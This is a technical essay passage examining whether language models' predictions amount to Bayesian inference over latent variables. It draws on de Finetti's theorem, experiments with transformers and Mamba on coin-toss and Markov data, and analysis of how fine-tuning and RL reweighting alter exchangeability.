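Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from normal distributions, and the activations for different means lay along a curve. When they moved the last-layer activations halfway along a straight line between the points for means of 300 and 700, the predicted distribution became too wide. Moving them along the curve preserved the distribution's shape much better. Because the last layer feeds directly into the output, this result shows more about how the network encodes its prediction than about what it remembers.

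In another of their experiments, the mean of the numbers changed from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000. The model's predicted mean soon reached the new value. Its predicted spread widened after the switch and returned to normal after about 300 tokens, when the average of all the numbers was still below 400. The model behaved as if the mean could change, since a running tally over the whole list, or a posterior over one fixed mean, would have adapted far more slowly.

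Editing activations at an earlier layer could directly test whether the network carries its belief forward. Suppose we change the activations at one token so that the probe reads "high" instead of "low", then track the predictions over many continuations. If the network carries forward a belief about a static variable, the edit should keep influencing distant predictions. If the belief is about a state that switches with probability 0.1 at each step, the influence should shrink by about a fifth per step. If the network recomputes its belief from the original tokens every time, the edit should affect the prediction at that token but have little direct effect on later ones.

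## From a theorem about sequences to a claim about a model

A claim such as "the model has inferred which coin it is seeing" goes well beyond the theorems about symmetric laws. To get from the theorems to the claim, we need six premises:

1. Training brings the model's law close to the law of its training data.
2. That law has a suitable symmetry, such as exchangeability or Markov exchangeability.
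3. A law with that symmetry is a mixture.
4. The static latent of the mixture is unique.
5. The network computes a posterior over this latent.
6. The latent stands for something in the world, such as a document's topic or the coin that someone tossed.

The representation theorems establish only premises 3 and 4, and only for infinite sequences. The other premises depend on evidence about the training, the data, the network's internals and the world.

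### Low loss and rare prompts

Training minimises an average loss, so it barely constrains what a model does after prompts it almost never sees. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a tiny language whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. A prompt such as abaa can't occur in this language, so two models can complete it differently and both still have the lowest possible loss.

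The researchers checked whether a transformer trained on this language would at least complete such prompts so that the a's and b's were equal in number. It did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. They then trained two more models with an extra loss term that rewarded balanced completions in one and discouraged them in the other. All three reached the same test loss but produced balanced completions at very different rates.

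Most prompts in ordinary use are rare rather than impossible, but the problem is nearly as bad for them. Suppose a prompt has probability one in a trillion, and the correct answer follows it with probability 0.9. A model that gives this answer probability 0.01, but matches the data everywhere else, diverges from the data's law by about four trillionths of a nat, which is too little for any realistic measurement of the loss to detect.

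Reizinger and colleagues proved a general version for the mixtures of HMMs that Xie and colleagues used to explain in-context learning. However small a divergence we allow, for every sufficiently long prompt length, some law within that divergence of the mixture gives the wrong answer. This law can differ for each length, and the proof gives no reason to think that training would find it. But the result means that a low loss alone can't guarantee Bayesian answers to long prompts.

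### Prompts unlike the training data

In *A Research Question*, Huszár asks what a model should do when none of the components it learned fits the prompt. Suppose we train a transformer on sequences in which a certain symbol has probability 2/3 in half of the sequences and 1/3 in the other half, and then give it a sequence in which the probability is 1/2.

An exact Bayesian predictor would keep shifting its weight between its two components. If one symbol leads the other by d, the odds are 2ᵈ to 1 for the component that favors the leading symbol. After 100 fair tosses the lead is typically about 8, so the odds are 256 to 1 and the predicted probability of the leading symbol is about 0.665. The predictor then has nearly all its weight on a wrong component, and it may later move nearly all of it to the other, which is also wrong. Predicting 2/3 adds about 0.085 bits per toss to the average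 log loss compared with predicting one half, which the predictor could do by always giving the two components equal weight.

Training does little to determine how the transformer behaves on sequences with equal numbers of each symbol, because such sequences are rare in its training data. About one in 4,500 sequences of 100 symbols has exactly 50 of each, and fewer than one in 10²⁷ sequences of 1,000 symbols has exactly 500 of each.

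In *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in small experiments and found that transformers were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single component. They compare this to tempered Bayesian inference, which weakens the evidence by raising the likelihood to a power below one. With a power of 0.1, a lead of 8 in Huszár's example gives odds of only 1.7 to 1 and a prediction of about 0.545, which is much closer to the truth.

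They also found that transformers could combine learned rules even after prompts that are impossible under the training mixture. For these prompts, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, so there is no posterior to compare with. They conclude that no form of generalised Bayesian inference that uses only the training data can explain this behaviour. The closely related *Transcending Bayesian Inference* hypothesises that transformers learn general algorithms as well as fitting the mixture.

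These findings count against a posterior over the *training* components, but a wider prior might still account for them. Aswadi and colleagues found that transformers trained on many tasks behaved as if tasks outside the training list were possible. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard of rational completion, based on Solomonoff's prior, for prompts that break a rule of the training language. This prior gives some weight to every pattern that a computer program can produce, and more weight to patterns with shorter programs. A prior this wide can fit almost any completion, so it explains a model's behaviour only if we derive the predictions before looking at the completions.

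### Exchangeable documents

Researchers who train transformers on coin tosses know the data are exchangeable because they generated them that way. Ordinary text is not exchangeable word by word, so anyone who applies the argument to language models must find larger units whose order doesn't matter.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Can Naturally Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, treat a whole document, or a question together with its answer, as a single observation. In one example, a patient answers questions about their mental health. A traditional Bayesian model would include the patient's mental state as a latent variable with a prior. Ye and colleagues want to avoid such "fictitious" parameters, because nobody observes them and a mental state is hard to define. Following de Finetti, they attribute the uncertainty to the answers the patient has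 not yet given, much as Fong and colleagues attribute it to missing observations.

On this view, a sequence model needs nothing added to be Bayesian. Pretraining fits its predictions directly to observed sequences. Ye and colleagues equate this with empirical Bayes, which means choosing the prior that makes the observed data most probable. Predictive resampling then gives the posterior.

Ye and colleagues call their main observation tautological, and it is for a model with an exchangeable law, but whether a given model has such a law is an open question. They tested several designs on linear regression, where they could calculate the correct posterior. A standard GPT-2 architecture with 9 million parameters predicted poorly on sequences longer than those in training, and it did better without the part that encodes positions. A transformer with only 0.2 million parameters, designed to ignore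 the order of past examples, did much better than both. With one coefficient, its posterior was close to the correct one after training on sequences of only 8 examples (a divergence of 0.08). With eight coefficients, the divergence was 6.2 after training on sequences of 8 examples and 0.19 after training on sequences of 128.

As with TabPFN, though, ignoring the order of past examples guarantees the order condition but not the swap condition. Ye and colleagues state that a simple one-layer transformer defines an exchangeable model whatever its weights, but their formula gives a counterexample. If the input is always 1, the prior and noise variances are 1, and the weight is 2, then the first response has variance 2. The model predicts that the second response will equal the first plus an independent error with variance 1.5, so the second has variance 3.5. In an exchangeable sequence, the two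 variances would be equal.

They also acknowledge that real models can be exchangeable only over finite sequences, and that their theory doesn't account for the resulting error.

### A limit that no document reaches

The theorems define the latent as a limit over an infinite sequence. The infinite length matters for uniqueness, because the probabilities of sequences up to a fixed length don't determine the prior. For example, suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.211 or 0.789 (more exactly, 1/2 ± 1/√12), each with probability one half. Every sequence of up to three tosses then has the same probability as under a uniform prior. The priors first differ at four tosses, where four heads in a row have probability 0.194 under the two-valued prior and 0.2 under the uniform one. In general, a prior with m possible biases can match the uniform prior on all sequences of up to 2m − 1 tosses.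 If a model can only handle 255 tosses, we can't tell from its probabilities whether its latent has 128 possible values or a continuum of them.

Letting the model continue forever can make the problem worse. Suppose a transformer reads only the latest L tokens and always gives every token positive probability. Its endless text is a Markov chain whose states are runs of L tokens, and the chain can get from any run to any other. All its texts therefore have the same long-run frequencies. Taken literally, the limit contains no latent variable that differs between texts, even if a text's opening affects later tokens for an extremely long time.

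In practice, the latent has to be a quantity that nearly converges within the model's context window. Aswadi and colleagues' 450 simulated tosses were enough to estimate a coin's bias closely. But such a latent is approximate, and its value can depend on where we stop the sequence.

The mixture is also unique only once the kind of component is fixed, because every law can be written as a mixture in many other ways. Even when the components are independent draws, the theorem gives a distribution over all possible symbol distributions, not a meaningful parameter. Fortini and Petrone explain how a parameter can arise from the predictions. If the predictions depend on the past only through some summary, such as the sample mean, then under suitable conditions the summary converges and its limit is the parameter. This gives a reason to call the latent variable "the mean", but the reason concerns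 prediction rather than how the data were generated.

### A network that only counts

Add-one smoothing is a hard case for the premise that the network computes a posterior. It makes exactly the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture of Markov chains with independent, uniform priors on the rows of the transition matrix. Yet it stores only transition counts, and its calculation never uses a transition matrix or a probability distribution over such matrices.

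Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, found that trained networks can work this way. They studied Mamba, a type of network that carries a fixed-size state from token to token instead of rereading earlier text. They trained it on random Markov chains whose first symbol was equally likely to be any symbol, which makes the smoothing rule exactly optimal for uniform rows. A single-layer Mamba closely matched the rule.

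To see how, Bondaschi and colleagues examined a simplified version of the network. At each step it multiplies its state by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a term that depends on the latest transition. After training, the factor was almost exactly 1, so old transitions kept their full weight and the state became a running table of counts. Other learned weights selected the counts for the current symbol, and the output layer added the smoothing constant and rescaled the results to sum to 1. They proved that a network of this form can reproduce the rule exactly. In another experiment, with the full network, a special token marked the switch to a new chain. The factor dropped to 0 at that token, which erased the counts.

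*Bayes-filtered transformers* (Wei, 2025) describes an ideally trained transformer as Bayesian by construction "even though it never explicitly represents a posterior". The counting network fits this description well.

One can reply that the counts are the posterior in another notation. With two symbols, they determine the Beta distribution for each row of the transition matrix, and we would ordinarily say that a program that stores a Beta distribution as two numbers has stored the distribution.

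Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, make this reply precise. An interpretation of a machine assigns each of its internal states a probability distribution over some hidden variable. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input arrives, the machine moves to a state whose distribution is the one Bayes' rule requires. For example, a machine that counts two kinds of observation has a consistent interpretation in which the counts stand for a distribution over a coin's bias.

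But this makes it easy to attribute beliefs to a machine. Virgo and colleagues show that a machine which stores only the difference between the two counts can be inferring which of two particular coins is in use, and they suggest that the same interpretation can apply to the full counter. The full counter would then have two different sets of beliefs, and we couldn't determine from its internal workings which set is right. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation in which there is nothing to infer.

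We can narrow down the interpretations by requiring them to match the machine's predictions too. After 5 ones and 27 zeros, someone choosing between Shalizi's two coins would give the next symbol a 0.25 probability of being a one, whereas the add-one rule gives 0.176. This difference rules out the two-coin interpretation, but the test uses only the predictor's law. A network that stored the whole text and recounted it at each step would also pass, as would an enormous lookup table. If "computes a posterior" means only that the internal state determines the posterior, it is true of every predictor with the right law, and we learn nothing from it about how this network works.

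A stricter standard would require the network to use the same stored quantity for several purposes. With a posterior, one can both predict the next symbol and say how likely it is that the coin favours heads. A network that outputs only the smoothed count can't do the second, although its state contains the information needed.

Other priors also provide better tests. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) contrasts independent rows with a hierarchical prior, under which contexts share information. The optimal prediction is still a posterior mean, but it has no simple formula in terms of the current context's counts. A network that matches it must weigh counts from different contexts by the evidence they jointly provide about the shared distribution, which is harder to dismiss as mere counting. For mixtures of HMMs, Ray and colleagues could also read the joint beliefs from a transformer's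 activations.

### Tools for prediction or mechanisms in the world

Even if a network stores a posterior over a latent, the latent need not correspond to anything outside the network. De Finetti would not have expected it to. Fortini and Petrone explain that, in his view, probability applies to observable events, and we assign probabilities to parameters only as a step towards predicting those events. Exchangeability is a judgement that the order of observations carries no information, not a physical property of the process.

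Fortini and Petrone therefore warn against a common way of stating the theorem, that the data are independent draws from F, given F. This wording can misleadingly suggest that there is a true F.

De Finetti could even explain why people who believe in a true, fixed probability make good predictions. They would estimate it by the observed frequency. After many observations, an exchangeable predictor's probability of success is close to that same frequency, so their method works whether or not the fixed probability exists.

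This reading needs some adjustment for a language model. A statistician judges data to be exchangeable because of what she knows about their origin, whereas a model's distribution over sequences either is exchangeable or isn't, and we can check by comparing probabilities. If it is, de Finetti's reading lets us say that the model predicts like someone who is uncertain about a fixed frequency, without committing us to the existence of anything that has that frequency.

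On the realist reading, the latent is part of the mechanism that produced the data, such as a coin or an author's choice of subject. This reading is reasonable in controlled experiments. If researchers toss a different coin for each training sequence, the long-run frequency in a sequence is that coin's bias, and a model that matches the data has a latent that stands for the coin. But the researchers draw this correspondence from their knowledge of how they made the data. It can also be inexact, as with Aswadi and colleagues' transformers, whose predictions allowed for urns outside the training list.

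For ordinary text, a model's law can't establish the realist reading, because a process can have the law of a mixture even though nobody drew a latent variable. The Pólya urn is an example. Virgo and colleagues' test can't establish the realist reading either, because it applies only to the machine and not to its surroundings. They point out that a machine can update its beliefs flawlessly in a world whose causal structure is quite different from the one those beliefs describe.

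A realist therefore needs another kind of evidence, preferably from changing the supposed mechanism. Suppose someone claims that a model's latent is the topic of an article. The inferred latent should then change when the same journalist writes about another topic for the same newspaper, and stay roughly the same when a different journalist covers the original topic for another newspaper. A latent that followed the newspaper's house style would fail both tests, even though it could predict words equally well in a collection where each newspaper had its own topic.

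### What post-training changes

The language models most people use have had further training after learning to predict text. Such a model still has a law, because we can multiply its next-token probabilities. But this law is no longer close to that of the pretraining data, so the first premise fails.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, describes what takes its place. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, so its law moves towards the distribution of those answers. We could then restart the argument with the new data, and ask whether *they* have a symmetry. Reinforcement learning is different because the model is not imitating a data set. It learns to produce answers with a high reward r, usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The best possible law under this objective gives an answer y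 to a prompt x the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(y | x)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model's law, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Practical methods only approximate this optimum.

Reweighting can destroy the symmetry that the argument depends on. Suppose the reference law comes from the rule (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), where r now counts ones, and the answer is a string of three symbols. If the reward doubles the weight of 101 but not of 110, then 101 becomes twice as probable as 110, and the reweighted law is not exchangeable.

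A reward that ignores order can also undermine the conclusion. Suppose each answer consists of two binary symbols, and the reward multiplies the weight of 01 and 10 by four, perhaps because people prefer a balanced list. The reference model gives 00 and 11 a probability of 1/3 each, and 01 and 10 a probability of 1/6 each. Reweighting swaps these probabilities. The new law is still exchangeable, but a one in the first position now lowers the probability of a one in the second from 1/2 to 1/3. This cannot happen in a mixture of independent draws, so the new law does not have de Finetti's latent variable.

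The old latent is still present in a weaker sense. We can produce the new law by drawing a coin's bias from a prior that favours values near one half, then drawing a pair of symbols from that coin's reweighted distribution. But the two symbols are no longer independent given the bias, so this is not the mixture the theorem describes.

Fan calls the optimal law a generalised posterior, with the reference model as the prior and the reward in the role of the evidence. The term is legitimate, but this posterior is a distribution over *answers*. A high reward for an answer is not evidence about which coin someone tossed, so a model can be Bayesian in Fan's sense without having inferred anything about a latent variable in the data.

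The experiments on post-trained models, including those of Falck and colleagues, do not isolate the effect of post-training. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?* tested instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, now several generations old, on recommending flights by inferring a user's preferences. The models did much worse than an optimal Bayesian model and did not improve as they received more information. Separating the effect of post-training from other differences would require running the same test on a model before and after post-training.

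Such a comparison could also replace the argument's first two premises. The representation theorems apply to any law with the right symmetry, wherever the law came from. If a post-trained model passed a block-swap test on long lists, we would have evidence about the model's own law and would not need to argue from its training text.
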